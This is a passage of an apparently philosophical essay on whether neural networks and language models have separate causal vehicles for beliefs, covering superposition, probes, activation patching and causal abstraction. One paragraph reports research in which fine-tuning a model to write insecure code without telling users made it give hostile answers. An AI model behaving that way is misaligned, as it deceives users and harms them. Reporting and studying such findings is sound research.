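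Their conclusion is conditional, since they don't claim that brains work like this. They also set aside networks that researchers offer only as an account of how the brain implements a more traditional kind of memory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* mentions the objection that networks without feedback are too weak to explain even short-term memory. That may make them poor models of people, but it doesn't show whether the items in them can act separately.

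### How much the propositions overlapped

The codes that Ramsey and colleagues gave their propositions suggest that some propositions were easier to separate than others. The first eight input units represent the subject and the last eight represent the predicate.

| Proposition | Units 1–8 | Units 9–16 |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 |
| Dogs have paws | 11000011 | 00110011 |
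| Cats have fur | 11001100 | 00001111 |
| Cats have paws | 11001100 | 00110011 |
| Fish have gills | 11110000 | 00000011 |
| Fish have eggs (added) | 11110000 | 11001000 |

Units 9 and 10 are off for all 16 of the original propositions and on for "Fish have eggs". So someone could add that proposition to the first network by hand by changing only the eight weights that lead from those two units to the hidden layer. With the right values, "Fish have eggs" would produce the same hidden pattern as "Fish have gills", so the network would classify it as true, and the other 16 answers would not change. The differences between the two trained networks were widespread because Ramsey and colleagues trained the second one on all 17 propositions, not because the new proposition had to affect every weight.

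"Cats have paws" is much harder to isolate. Its code is the code for "Cats have fur" plus the code for "Dogs have paws" minus the code for "Dogs have fur". Any change to the weights into the hidden layer that preserves the totals for those three propositions must therefore preserve the totals for "Cats have paws". This proposition fits the argument much better. Whether an item can change alone seems to depend on how independent its code is of the others, not only on whether the network spreads information out.

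### Clusters and the belief that acted

*A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis* (Calvo Garzon, 1999) recounts Andy Clark's reply that Ramsey and colleagues had described their networks at too low a level. Clark pointed to clusters of activation patterns in the hidden layer, such as those for vowels and consonants in NETtalk. He thought that if a network's hidden pattern falls in a cluster rightly labelled "dogs have fur", we can say that the network gave its answer because it believed at that moment that dogs have fur.

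Ramsey and colleagues had already considered a version of this reply that used exact patterns. They objected that beliefs last, while a layer can have only one pattern at a time. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, for example, but you rarely think about it. The network's disposition to produce a certain pattern does last, but the same weights underlie all its dispositions, so Ramsey and colleagues could not make sense of one acting while another stayed idle. This is a good objection to treating clusters as stored beliefs, but it has less force against Shea, who wants a vehicle for what the network represents now. Even if a cluster shows what Clouseau is thinking, though, it doesn't show whether his belief about the hotel or his belief about the train led him to think it.

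Clark also used clusters to answer the argument about psychological kinds. He bet that any system complex enough to have beliefs would turn out to have meaningful clusters, which different believers could share even if their weights had nothing in common. Stephen Stich and Ted Warfield replied in 1995 that Clark would win the bet only if he compared networks with the same architecture as NETtalk, and that this would be uninteresting. Networks with 80, 800 or 8,000 hidden units might pronounce English equally well but have quite different clusters. Calvo Garzon thinks Laakso and Cottrell's colour networks favour Clark, but those networks had at most ten hidden units, and he calls the result a stand-off.

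Calvo Garzon nevertheless sides with Ramsey and colleagues, because he thinks clusters cause nothing. He accepts that genes are causes, since they consist of DNA molecules, but says a cluster is a statistical abstraction that doesn't have activation patterns as its parts. This contrast matters less than it seems, because a methane concentration in the flammable range doesn't have exact concentrations as its parts either, and it can still be why a room caught fire. Molecules are parts of the gas rather than of its concentration, just as units are parts of the layer rather than of the cluster.

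Another of Clark's proposals doesn't require a separate state for each belief. It counts a belief as a cause of an action if the person would not have acted without it. In *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich gives the example of seeing a car crash and dialling 999. He wouldn't have dialled without the belief that there had been a crash, but he would have dialled whether or not he believed that cats have fur.

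Stich objects that the test fails for Clouseau. Suppose Clouseau used his belief about the train and never thought about the hotel. Without that belief, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion, so the test would imply that the belief about the train wasn't a cause, although it was. Simple tests of this kind fail in the same way for any cause that has a backup. The usual remedy is to ask what would have happened without the cause if the backup had stayed idle, as it actually did. But this requires a way to tell when the belief about the hotel is idle, and Ramsey and colleagues deny that their networks provide one.

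### Whether beliefs need separate vehicles

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, finds a gap earlier in the argument. Ramsey and colleagues infer that because no separate part of the network represents a given proposition, its representation plays no causal role. This follows only if a representation must be a separate part to cause anything, and Egan says they never argue for that. Researchers who work with distributed representations generally assume that these representations do cause things.

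Egan adds that common sense doesn't require beliefs to be discrete at every level of description. Geneticists treat the sickle-cell gene as a single cause of disease, and they can be right even if the structure that realises it has no special place in the laws of biochemistry. (The example is not ideal, because biochemists had known for decades that the disease results from a change to one amino acid in haemoglobin.) In the same way, a belief might be discrete at the psychological level without being a discrete part of a network. Egan also thinks that ordinary discreteness is looser than Ramsey and colleagues suggest. In her version of the story, when Henry forgets that he has unplugged the phone, he must also forget that he has unplugged something.

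This is a reasonable defence of common sense, which involves few assumptions about how the brain stores anything. It is less help to someone looking for vehicles, because if two beliefs have exactly the same vehicle, that vehicle can't explain why only one of them acted. A realist who wants vehicles to explain such differences still has to find something in the network that differs between the two beliefs.

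### Spread out or stored on top of one another

People in this dispute often conflate two ways of storing information. An item is *distributed* if it is spread over many units or weights. Two items are *superposed* if they use the same units or weights, which is roughly how Tim van Gelder defined superposition, according to LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*. Ramsey and colleagues discuss an example of information that is distributed but not superposed. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, but someone who knew the addresses could erase that sentence without changing the others.

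Clark's *Superpositional connectionism* (1993) argues that superposition is what makes distributed networks distinctive, since conventional programs can also break a concept into many small features. Daniel Haybron made a similar distinction in 2000, in reply to a later paper by Ramsey, which argued that contents stored in a network do not help explain its behaviour. Haybron argues that any difficulty in explaining behaviour by one stored item comes from superposition, not distribution. He then develops a preliminary account of causation in networks, based on one of Clark's, on which even superposed items can explain what a network does, and argues that such explanations are informative.

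Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel had already tried to answer Ramsey and colleagues in their 1994 paper, *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*. The paper attributes to Ramsey and colleagues the idea that when the units and connections encoding one item are active, every item encoded there is active too, and it presents a network as a counterexample. Egan says that a single distributed representation can be added to this network or deleted from it. Ramsey replied that none of the model's features is both truly distributed and able to act separately. The same objection could apply to "Fish have eggs", which is easy to add because eight of the weights encode nothing else.

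But items can be separable even when they share every weight. For example, a memory might have two input units and one output unit that computes their weighted sum. The cue (1, 1) stands for a question about the train, and (1, −1) stands for a question about the hotel. The correct output for both is 1. Weights of (0.5, 0.5) produce 1 for the train and 0 for the hotel, while weights of (0.5, −0.5) do the reverse. Adding the two sets gives (1, 0), which produces the correct output for both cues.

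We delete the hotel by subtracting (0.5, −0.5). This changes both weights but leaves the answer about the train at 1. We can also tell which item produced a given answer. When the cue for the train arrives, the train's share of the weights contributes 1 to the total and the hotel's share contributes 0. This works because the cues are at right angles. If they were not, each item would contribute to the other's answer, and would contribute more as the angle between the cues narrowed.

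So superposition alone doesn't prevent items from acting separately. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that their argument would be in serious trouble if someone found a hidden discrete code in networks like theirs, and this memory has such a code. However, the finished weights are 1 and 0, and nothing in them separates the train from the hotel, so it may seem that we have divided a single cause into two imaginary ones.

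### Constituents that disappear into a sum

Philosophers had a parallel dispute about structured contents. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". They proposed that this is because both thoughts have the same parts, which the mind can rearrange. A critic of networks could then ask where those parts are if a network represents a thought as a single pattern of activity.

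Paul Smolensky answered with the *tensor product*. He gives a list of numbers to each *filler*, such as John, and to each *role*, such as being the one who loves. To bind a filler to a role, he multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other. He then adds the results for all the filler-role pairs. Suppose John is (2, 1), Mary is (1, 3), the role of lover is (1, 1), and the role of loved one is (1, −1).

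| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John as lover | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Mary as loved one | 1 | −1 | 3 | −3 |
| "John loves Mary" | 3 | 1 | 4 | −2 |

"Mary loves John" has the pattern (3, −1, 4, 2), which differs from the pattern for "John loves Mary". To find the lover in "John loves Mary", we average units 1 and 2, then units 3 and 4, which gives (2, 1), the values for John. Taking half the difference within each pair instead gives (1, 3), the values for Mary.

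Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that the constituents are not present in the network's state. Anyone who writes "John loves Mary" also writes "John", but when the four units are at 3, 1, 4 and −2, the pattern for "John", (2, 2, 1, 1), doesn't occur anywhere. It is only one of endlessly many lists of numbers that we could subtract from the total. They argued that something absent cannot cause anything, so the constituents cannot explain how the network treats the thought.

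In a 1995 reply, Smolensky gave up the claim that constituents are causes. He held that the units and weights alone cause the network's behaviour, step by step, but that constituents still explain the regularities in that behaviour. Such explanations resemble Jackson and Pettit's program explanations. Anyone who requires vehicles to be causes would have to deny that the constituents have vehicles.

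Smolensky may have conceded too much. When an orchestra plays a chord, the air at any point has only one pressure at each moment, but a tuning fork will ring if the chord includes its note. The note affects the fork even though no separate wave carries it. Similarly, suppose a later part of the network takes two averages, one of units 1 and 2 and one of units 3 and 4. Replacing Mary with Ann, represented by (2, 2), changes the pattern to (4, 0, 3, −1). All four activities change, but the averages are still 2 and 1. Replacing John would change the averages. The later part of the network therefore responds to who the lover is and not to who is loved.

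This also limits how many ways of dividing the sum are relevant. We could split (3, 1, 4, −2) into (3, 0, 0, −2) and (0, 1, 4, 0), but this later part of the network would not respond to one piece but not the other. If nothing in the network combined the units in a way that picked out the lover, Fodor and McLaughlin would be right that "John as lover" was causally idle, even though a researcher could still recover it.

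Smolensky chose his roles and fillers, and a trained network need not use anything like them. In 2019 Tom McCoy, Smolensky and two colleagues found that tensor products closely approximated the internal states of some recurrent networks trained to copy or reorder digits. The networks still gave mostly correct outputs when the approximations replaced their internal states. But for several networks trained on ordinary sentences, the best approximations did little better than lists of words with no structure.

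Fodor and McLaughlin also objected that networks with the right structure have it only by luck, because training could equally produce one that understood "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the common reply that conventional programs have the same problem, since a programmer could write one with the same gap. The objection is about why minds have structured thoughts, and it does not affect whether a constituent can be a cause in a network that has such thoughts.

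### Nearly independent directions

Researchers now think superposition is common in trained networks. In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic trained small networks to store more features than they had hidden units. When few features were present at once, the networks learned a separate direction for each feature, and these directions overlapped. Some networks with two hidden units stored five features, with directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

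In the pentagon, a single feature with a strength of 1 produces a position of 1 along its own direction, 0.31 along each neighbouring direction and −0.81 along the other two. If output units activate only above 0.31, only the unit for that feature activates. But when two features that are not neighbours are both present at strength 1, each has a position of only 0.19, while the absent feature between them has 0.62. The units for the two present features stay inactive, and the unit for the absent one activates. Whether a feature can act separately therefore depends on which other features are present, a possibility that neither side in the older dispute had much reason to consider.

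Overlapping features interfere less in larger layers. Two random directions in a layer of 4,096 units typically overlap by about 1/64, so adding 1 along the first usually moves the pattern by less than 0.02 along the second. A hundred features present at once, each with a strength of 1, would typically disturb another by about 0.16. In 2025 Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore reported that open language models have strong superposition of this kind, with overlaps that shrink as the models get wider. They think this helps explain why wider models make fewer errors. If they are right, interference between features contributes to a model's errors, and making the model wider reduces that interference without eliminating it.

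Ramsey and colleagues were mainly concerned with stored beliefs, which a network holds in its weights. Recent methods for editing weights also exploit independence. AlphaEdit, which Junfeng Fang and colleagues published in 2025, changes a fact stored in a language model by adjusting weights only in directions that the inputs for other facts hardly use. "Fish have eggs" was easy to add for the same reason. AlphaEdit's restriction considerably improved several earlier editing methods, some of which had damaged a model's other knowledge after many edits.

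Also in 2025, Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues described a method that splits a network's weights into parts that add up to the original weights, chosen so that each input needs as few parts as possible. It recovered the known mechanisms of some small test networks, including one with superposed features. The parts it found are close to the hidden discrete code that Ramsey and colleagues challenged their critics to find, but success on test networks is weak evidence about a large language model.

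Other results suggest that some changes will not stay separate. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025, and in *Nature* in 2026, that training GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user also made it give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions, about a fifth of the time on a selected set. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues later found, in smaller models with the same problem, that removing a single direction from the models' activity suppressed most of the bad behaviour. Removing the same direction also worked in models trained on different harmful data. The training therefore seems to have strengthened one general state with many effects, rather than spilling over, through superposition, into whatever shared the same weights. If so, even a network that stored every item on its own weights could have changed in the same way.

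## Testing candidate vehicles by intervention

Much of the evidence that networks represent things comes from *probes*. A probe is a separate, usually very simple program that researchers train to predict some property of the input from a layer's activity. If it succeeds on new inputs, the layer carries information about that property. As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out, some philosophers think that representing something is just carrying information about it, as smoke carries information about fire. On that view, there is no special obstacle to a language model representing the world.

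But a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. In the small network, a probe that subtracts the second activity from the first gets 0.1 for "cat" and −0.7 for "hot", so it always distinguishes the two vowels. The output unit adds the activities and gets 1.7 both times, so the rest of the network doesn't use the information the layer carries about which vowel it was.

Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, separate four things: whether a state carries information, whether that information would help the system reach its goals, whether later parts of the system could easily read it, and whether they do. Signals leaving the retina carry information about which object someone is looking at, but the brain has to process them a good deal before that information is easy to read. A rat looking for food in a maze might have easily readable information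 in its brain about the texture of the walls, but no use for it. A simple probe shows that information is present and easy to read, but not that any later part of the system reads it.

In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues removed information about particular grammatical properties from the layers of BERT, a language model, so that a linear probe could no longer detect those properties. They then measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. How well a probe had detected a property beforehand was a poor guide to how much removing it reduced the model's accuracy.

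### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposed three conditions that a pattern of activity must meet to represent a property in a system that performs some task:

1. *Information*: the pattern carries information about the property.
2. *Use*: the system uses that information to perform the task.
3. *Misrepresentation*: the pattern could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

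In the small network, the sum of the activities meets all three conditions for "vowel". The sum differs between vowels and the consonant, the output unit responds to it, and a cough that produced (0.7, 0.6) would make that unit fire even though a cough isn't a vowel. The difference between the activities carries information about which vowel is present, but it fails the second condition because the output unit doesn't respond to it.

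*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, so the same state might represent something during one task and nothing during another. This is a problem for anyone who wants a general list of what a model represents. It matters less here, because whether a state causes behaviour depends on which behaviour we ask about.

The third condition is more controversial. *Representation in large language models* leaves it out, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which proposes its own tests for beliefs, finds it redundant. Harding keeps it because, like Shea, she wants representation to explain a system's successes and misrepresentation to explain its failures.

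Deciding what counts as an error is also a problem. Suppose a network compares pairs of objects and wrongly treats one mismatched pair as a match. An algorithm with that exception written into it describes the network perfectly, and by its standard the network has misrepresented nothing. To say that the network made a mistake, we have to prefer a simpler algorithm that fits it slightly less well. Geiger, Harding and Icard acknowledge this in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, and suggest that the simpler algorithm may be the better explanation if the larger system treats the odd answer as something to correct. Experiments on the network's present state can't settle that, but they can test the second condition.

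### Swapping states between inputs

Researchers often test whether a network uses a state by running the network on two inputs, the *base* and the *source*. They copy part of the internal state from the source run into the base run and see whether the base run's answer changes. This is an *interchange intervention*, also known as activation patching. It is more informative than the removals Jonas and Kording tried on their microprocessor, because a hypothesis about what the copied state carries predicts a particular new answer, not just a failure.

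Geiger, Harding and Icard use such interventions to define what it takes for a network to implement an algorithm. They treat both as causal models, meaning sets of variables with rules that determine some variables' values from others. Call the detailed model L and the simpler one H. A mapping τ translates states of L into states of H, and a mapping ω translates interventions on L into interventions on H. The simpler model is a *causal abstraction* of the detailed one if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

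τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

On the left side of the equation, we intervene on the network, let it run and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention first, apply it to the algorithm and run the algorithm. The two results must match. If the interventions only set the inputs, the equation would require only that the network and the algorithm give the same answers and that the algorithm's variables can be read off the network, which is what a probe tests. When the equation also covers interventions on the network's internal states, it tests whether the network uses those variables.

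Their example is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to answer "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. With objects coded as 0 or 1, the answer is "yes" for both (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1). The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables. B₁ is 1 if the first pair matches, B₂ is 1 if the second pair matches, and the answer is "yes" if B₁ and B₂ are equal.

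The network that implements this algorithm has four units in its first hidden layer, which compute x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₁, x₃ − x₄ and x₄ − x₃ and replace negative results with 0. A matching pair therefore leaves both its units at 0, and a mismatched pair sets one of them to 1. Let *a* be the sum of the first two units and *b* the sum of the last two. The second hidden layer computes *a* − *b*, *b* − *a*, *a* and *b*, again replacing negatives with 0. The output unit adds the first two and subtracts 0.99 times each of the others, and a result of 0 or less means "yes".

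*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* omits the minus sign on those last two weights from its printed matrix, but the formula in the companion paper, *Causal Abstraction* (2023), includes it. The network needs the minus sign when neither pair matches. For (1, 0, 1, 0), the printed weights give an output of 1.98 and the wrong answer, "no". The corrected weights give −1.98, which the output unit turns into 0, so the answer is "yes".

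Next, we run the network on the input (1, 1, 1, 0), in which only the first pair matches. We then replace the values of the third and fourth hidden units with those from a run on (1, 1, 0, 0), in which both pairs match.

| | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Second hidden layer | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Output | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | 0 |
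| Network's answer | no | yes |
| Algorithm's B₁ and B₂ | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Algorithm's answer | no | yes |

The inputs stayed the same, but the network now gives the answer that the algorithm gives when someone sets B₂ to 1. So the vehicle for whether the second pair matches is the joint state of the third and fourth units. Neither unit is enough alone. For example, if the input is (1, 1, 0, 1), the third unit is already at 0 and the fourth is at 1, so copying only the third unit's value from a matching pair changes nothing, although the answer should flip.

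*Causal Abstraction* divides the step from network to algorithm into three operations. We ignore some variables (here, the second hidden layer), merge others (the third and fourth units become B₂), and merge some of their values. The patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1) both become "mismatched", because the next layer adds the two units' values and gets the same sum from both. The paper compares this last operation with Yablo's pigeon, which pecks at red targets whatever their shade.

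The algorithm describes the network only when the network's hidden values are ones that some input could produce. No input sets both of the first two units to 1, since x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ can't both be positive. If a researcher sets them both to 1 by hand while the second pair matches, the algorithm would answer "yes", because the mapping treats equal activities as a match. But the network outputs 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, which means "no". Interchange interventions largely avoid this problem when they copy whole states, but it can occur when they copy parts.

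### What a rotation reveals

Geiger and colleagues chose the weights of the equality network by hand so that each of the algorithm's variables would have its own units. Training rarely separates variables so neatly. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) illustrates the difficulty using a network that reports whether two inputs are both 1. Its weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees to give the activities of two hidden units, and it answers "yes" if those activities add up to more than 1.8. The input (0, 1) produces activities of (−0.34, 0.94), and (1, 1) produces (0.60, 1.28).

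Suppose we run the network on (0, 1) and want to change what the hidden layer carries about the first input from 0 to 1. If we copy unit 1 from the run on (1, 1), the pattern becomes (0.60, 0.94). Its activities add up to 1.54, so the answer is still "no". If we instead copy the pattern's position along the direction (0.94, 0.34), which is where the rotation sends the first input, we add 0.94 to unit 1 and 0.34 to unit 2. The pattern becomes (0.60, 1.28), its activities add up to 1.88, and the answer changes to "yes", as it should.

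Nobody knows the right rotation for a trained network in advance, so *distributed alignment search* learns one by gradient descent, the same kind of step-by-step adjustment that trains networks. The researcher freezes the network's weights, chooses an algorithm and adjusts the rotation until swaps along some of the rotated axes have the effects that the algorithm predicts. The score is the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

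*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* applies this to a network trained on the equality task, with random lists of numbers for the objects. The network answered correctly even for objects it had not met in training. In the first layer, the scores for the algorithm with two matching relations were as follows:

| What the swap copied for each relation | Accuracy |
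|---|---|
| The best group of neighbouring units | 0.60 |
| The units closest to the learned rotation | 0.73 |
| One rotated axis, in a layer of 16 units | 0.88 |
| Eight rotated axes, in a layer of 16 units | 1.00 |

No set of units in the search matched the algorithm's variables, but axes found by rotating the layer did. The search covered only groups of neighbouring units, so a scattered set might have matched better. The scores for the rotated axes are also the best of three runs, measured on the examples used to learn the rotation.

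A stronger reason to trust the result is that the same method failed with a different algorithm, which also solves the task but has the identity of the first object as its only intermediate variable. No rotation of any layer scored above 0.55 for this algorithm, where guessing would score about 0.5. The researchers also tested whether the axes for the first matching relation carried the identities of the two objects, from which later layers could compute whether they matched. They used a second rotation to look for a single object's identity within those axes, and it scored 0.51. So the first layer seems to carry the relation itself.

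A rotation is a fairly mild way of redescribing a layer, but Geiger, Harding and Icard also discuss a circuit that needs a more drastic one. In this circuit, D₁ registers whether the first pair matches, but D₂ computes the final answer from all four inputs without using D₁, so flipping D₁ has no effect on the answer. The circuit still counts as implementing the two-relation algorithm if an "intervention" on the first relation may also give D₂ a new rule, but that change creates the causal connection the intervention is meant to test. Geiger and colleagues accept the circuit as an implementation in a minimal sense, though not necessarily as a good explanation, and a theorem from 2025 suggests that without limits on redescription almost any algorithm would count as implemented. D₁ is not a vehicle if vehicles must cause behaviour in the system as it stands.

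### The board inside an Othello model

The best-known early experiment of this kind on a language model used the board game Othello. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model to continue lists of moves, without giving it the rules or telling it that there was a board. The moves it suggested were almost always legal. They then trained probes to read from the model's activity whether each of the 64 squares was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong about a fifth of the time, but probes with a hidden layer were wrong on less than 2 per cent of squares when applied to the best layer of the model.

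To find out whether the model used this information, they altered its activity until the probe's output showed that one piece had changed, then compared the model's suggested moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The intervention reduced the average number of errors per board from about 2.7 to about 0.1. The intervention worked equally well for boards that could never arise in a real game, so the model can't have been relying only on similar games from its training.

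In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues showed that linear probes did very well when trained to detect whether a square held a piece belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Since the players take turns, a black piece belongs to the player about to move on one turn and to the opponent on the next. Moving the activity along these new directions also changed the model's predicted moves as expected. The earlier linear probes had failed because they looked for the wrong content, and their failure made the board's vehicle seem more complicated than a set of directions. A researcher who can't find a simple vehicle for one content may therefore just have guessed the wrong content.

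### When a swap succeeds for the wrong reason

An intervention can also change a network's answer by a route that the network doesn't normally use. We can see this in the small network if we add the second output unit from earlier, which subtracts the second activity from the first. The consonant's pattern is (0.2, 0.1) and the pattern for "cat" is (0.9, 0.8), so this unit receives 0.1 in both cases. If we replace the consonant's whole pattern with the one for "cat", the unit still receives 0.1. But if we copy only unit 1's activity, the pattern becomes (0.9, 0.1) and the unit receives 0.8.

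This happens because unit 1 mixes two directions. The two sounds differ only along (1, 1), which the subtracting unit ignores because it responds to (1, −1). Copying unit 1 alone also moves the activity along (1, −1), so a difference that normally has no effect now changes the subtracting unit's output.

Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described this problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). They call the first kind of direction *disconnected* and the second *dormant*. In one experiment, they used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the language model GPT-2 Small usually completes with "Mary". They learned a direction in one of the model's components that seemed to encode the order of the names. Patching it cut the model's preference for the right name by nearly half, even though patching the component's entire activity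 didn't reduce the preference at all. The part of the direction that best distinguished the sentences was disconnected from the output, and the effect came from a part that barely varied between them. Using 100 directions instead of one didn't remove the problem.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers explanations we would want to accept. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

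The small network offers some support for both sides. Unit 1 is connected to the subtracting unit and helps explain why that unit responds differently to "cat" and "hot", so it would be odd to call its influence an illusion. But it would be wrong to conclude from the swap that the subtracting unit distinguishes "cat" from the consonant, because in normal operation it receives the same total from both. This problem isn't specific to directions, since the swap here involves a single unit. Any swap that copies part of a pattern can create a combination, such as (0.9, 0.1), that neither input produces.

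Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, suggest checking a learned part by comparing its effect with that of the whole state that contains it. In the example, copying unit 1 raises the subtracting unit's total by 0.7, copying unit 2 lowers it by 0.7, and copying both changes it by 0. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that the effects of parts at right angles to each other add up to the effect of the whole in this way, as long as the response is close to linear. So if a part has a larger effect than the whole, the rest of the state must be pushing the output in the opposite direction. The larger effect doesn't mean that the part isolates the content more cleanly.

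This matters for many published results. On CausalGym, a benchmark of grammatical tasks, distributed alignment search typically scores two to three times as high as copying the whole state. In one of their own tests, Tanyel and Ayvaz gave a small language model a film review and measured the model's preference for "terrible" over "great". Replacing the model's final internal state with one from a different review had exactly the same effect as replacing the review. Swapping a single learned direction within that state had three times the effect. Across six small models, swapping the direction had 2.0 to 4.8 times the effect of replacing the review.

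The excess effect comes largely from the training objective. The usual objective rewards a direction for having a larger effect, even after that effect matches the effect of changing the input. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead rewarded directions for matching the effect of changing the input, most of the excess disappeared at the final state in fourteen models. Earlier in the networks, directions trained in the usual way often had effects at places where copying the whole state had no significant effect, so those directions are doubtful candidates for vehicles.

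The equality experiment counted correct answers rather than measuring the size of an effect, so it could have missed an excessively large effect. Still, its learned rotations failed to make the other algorithm fit, which would be surprising if the method could achieve any result it was trained for.

### Moving activity from one model to another

If two models had the same vehicles, a researcher might be able to take a state from one and use it in the other. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* tests this with a small network trained to translate one model's activity into another's. For three pairs of models, the translation picked out the receiving model's own state for the same question, from a set of 20 questions, 45 to 50 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent by chance.

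The experiment then inserted translated states into the receiving model while it was writing, and checked whether the text resembled the original question more than it resembled the 19 others. There were 30 trials for each pair of models. When a state from Qwen2 was inserted into Phi-3, the text matched the original question in 7 of the 30 trials (23.3 per cent). It never did in a control condition that inserted the state for a different question. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047), and the trials were not fully independent because they used only ten questions, three times each.

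With Mistral as the receiving model, none of the trials succeeded, although the translations into Mistral were as accurate as those into Phi-3. This is another case in which a state carries readable information but has no detectable effect on what the model writes. The failure may be due to where or how the experiment inserted the state, so it doesn't show that Mistral has no suitable vehicle.

Even the successful case is weaker evidence for a shared vehicle than it sounds, because the translation network had learned to produce states similar to Phi-3's own. The result shows that such states influence Phi-3's text and that Qwen2's activity contains enough information to select among them. Two machines that store the same number in different codes could also pass this test if a converter translated between them.

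### Experiments on larger models

*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended the rotation search to Alpaca, a language model with seven billion weights, by learning how many rotated axes each variable needs instead of trying different numbers by hand. The task was to determine whether a price lay between two limits. An algorithm that checks each limit separately and combines the results had an interchange accuracy of about 0.9, while two other algorithms reached about 0.7.

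A harder test is whether variables found with one set of inputs still have the right effects with others. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a 2025 study by Jing Huang and colleagues that varied tasks in ways that shouldn't matter, such as giving the price in Turkish lira. Models tended to answer correctly when they matched the new input to an algorithm they already used, so the variables identified earlier could help predict which new questions a model would get right. Predicting success on new questions goes beyond controlling a few chosen examples, and is close to what Shea originally wanted vehicles to explain.

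In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced intermediate steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". They found a group of directions associated with Texas that were active before the model answered. When they suppressed these and activated the ones associated with California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had only memorised a link from Dallas to Austin, replacing Texas with California should not have produced California's capital. The result is good evidence that the model forms an intermediate representation of the US state containing the city, which later parts of the model use to find the capital.

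The same researchers found that the model chose rhymes in advance. Given a line that ended in "grab it", it usually wrote a second line ending in "rabbit", and directions for "rabbit" were already active before it started that line. When the researchers suppressed those directions, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. When they activated directions for another word at that point, the model wrote a sensible line leading up to that word in about 70 per cent of the poems they tried. The state affects both the word that ends the line and the words before it, so it is unlikely to merely reflect a word that the model was about to produce anyway.

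These experiments changed the real model, but the directions came from a simplified replacement trained to imitate it. The experiments often pushed directions well beyond their normal values, which risks creating states that no input would produce. The specific answers are some evidence that the effects weren't just due to this disruption, because a random disturbance might stop the model from saying "Austin" but would be unlikely to make it say "Sacramento".

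### What a successful swap shows about causes

If causes are difference-makers, a well-controlled swap is about as direct as evidence for a cause can be. The researcher sets the state from outside without changing the input, and the output changes as predicted. Causal abstraction also helps identify *which* property made the difference. A single swap changes both the exact pattern and the region it lies in, which was the basis of Baumgartner's objection. But the equation has to hold for every permitted way of producing a given value of a high-level variable. In the equality network, (1, 0) and (0, 1) must have the same effect on the answer, and they do. Once we know that the second pair is mismatched, we learn nothing more about the answer from knowing which of its units is active. This is a reason to cite the mismatch, rather than the exact pattern, as the difference-maker.

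In large networks, researchers can test only a sample of the possible swaps. A score of 0.9 means that one in ten of the tested swaps failed. These failures may be noise, or they may mean that the network uses a somewhat different variable from the one in the algorithm. The evidence for a particular region or direction is therefore usually approximate, even when the evidence that the layer matters is very strong.

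A swap that has no effect is harder to interpret, because the network may have a backup. In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported that when they disabled one attention layer of a language model, a later layer often made up for part of the loss. A state may therefore have caused the output on the original run even though the output would have been much the same without it. Stich raised the same problem about Clouseau's two beliefs. In an artificial network, researchers can at least prevent the later layer from compensating by holding it at its original activity while they change the earlier one.

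None of this will persuade someone who thinks that a cause must produce its effect. Each swap overwrites the activities of units, and so the contents of a chip's memory. The chip then multiplies and adds as usual. In the equality network, such a critic can say that the third unit went from 1 to 0 and that everything else followed from that. More swaps wouldn't settle the disagreement, because both sides predict the same result for each swap.

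The critic still has to explain why, in the trained equality network, copying values along rotated axes gave the right answers but copying groups of units did not. The natural explanation is that later units respond to certain weighted sums, and that copying along a rotated axis transfers a whole sum, while copying a group of units transfers only some of its terms. The critic can accept this and still deny that the sums produce anything, since they could be causally relevant without being efficacious, in Jackson and Pettit's sense.

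## Whether there is a fact about which state is the vehicle

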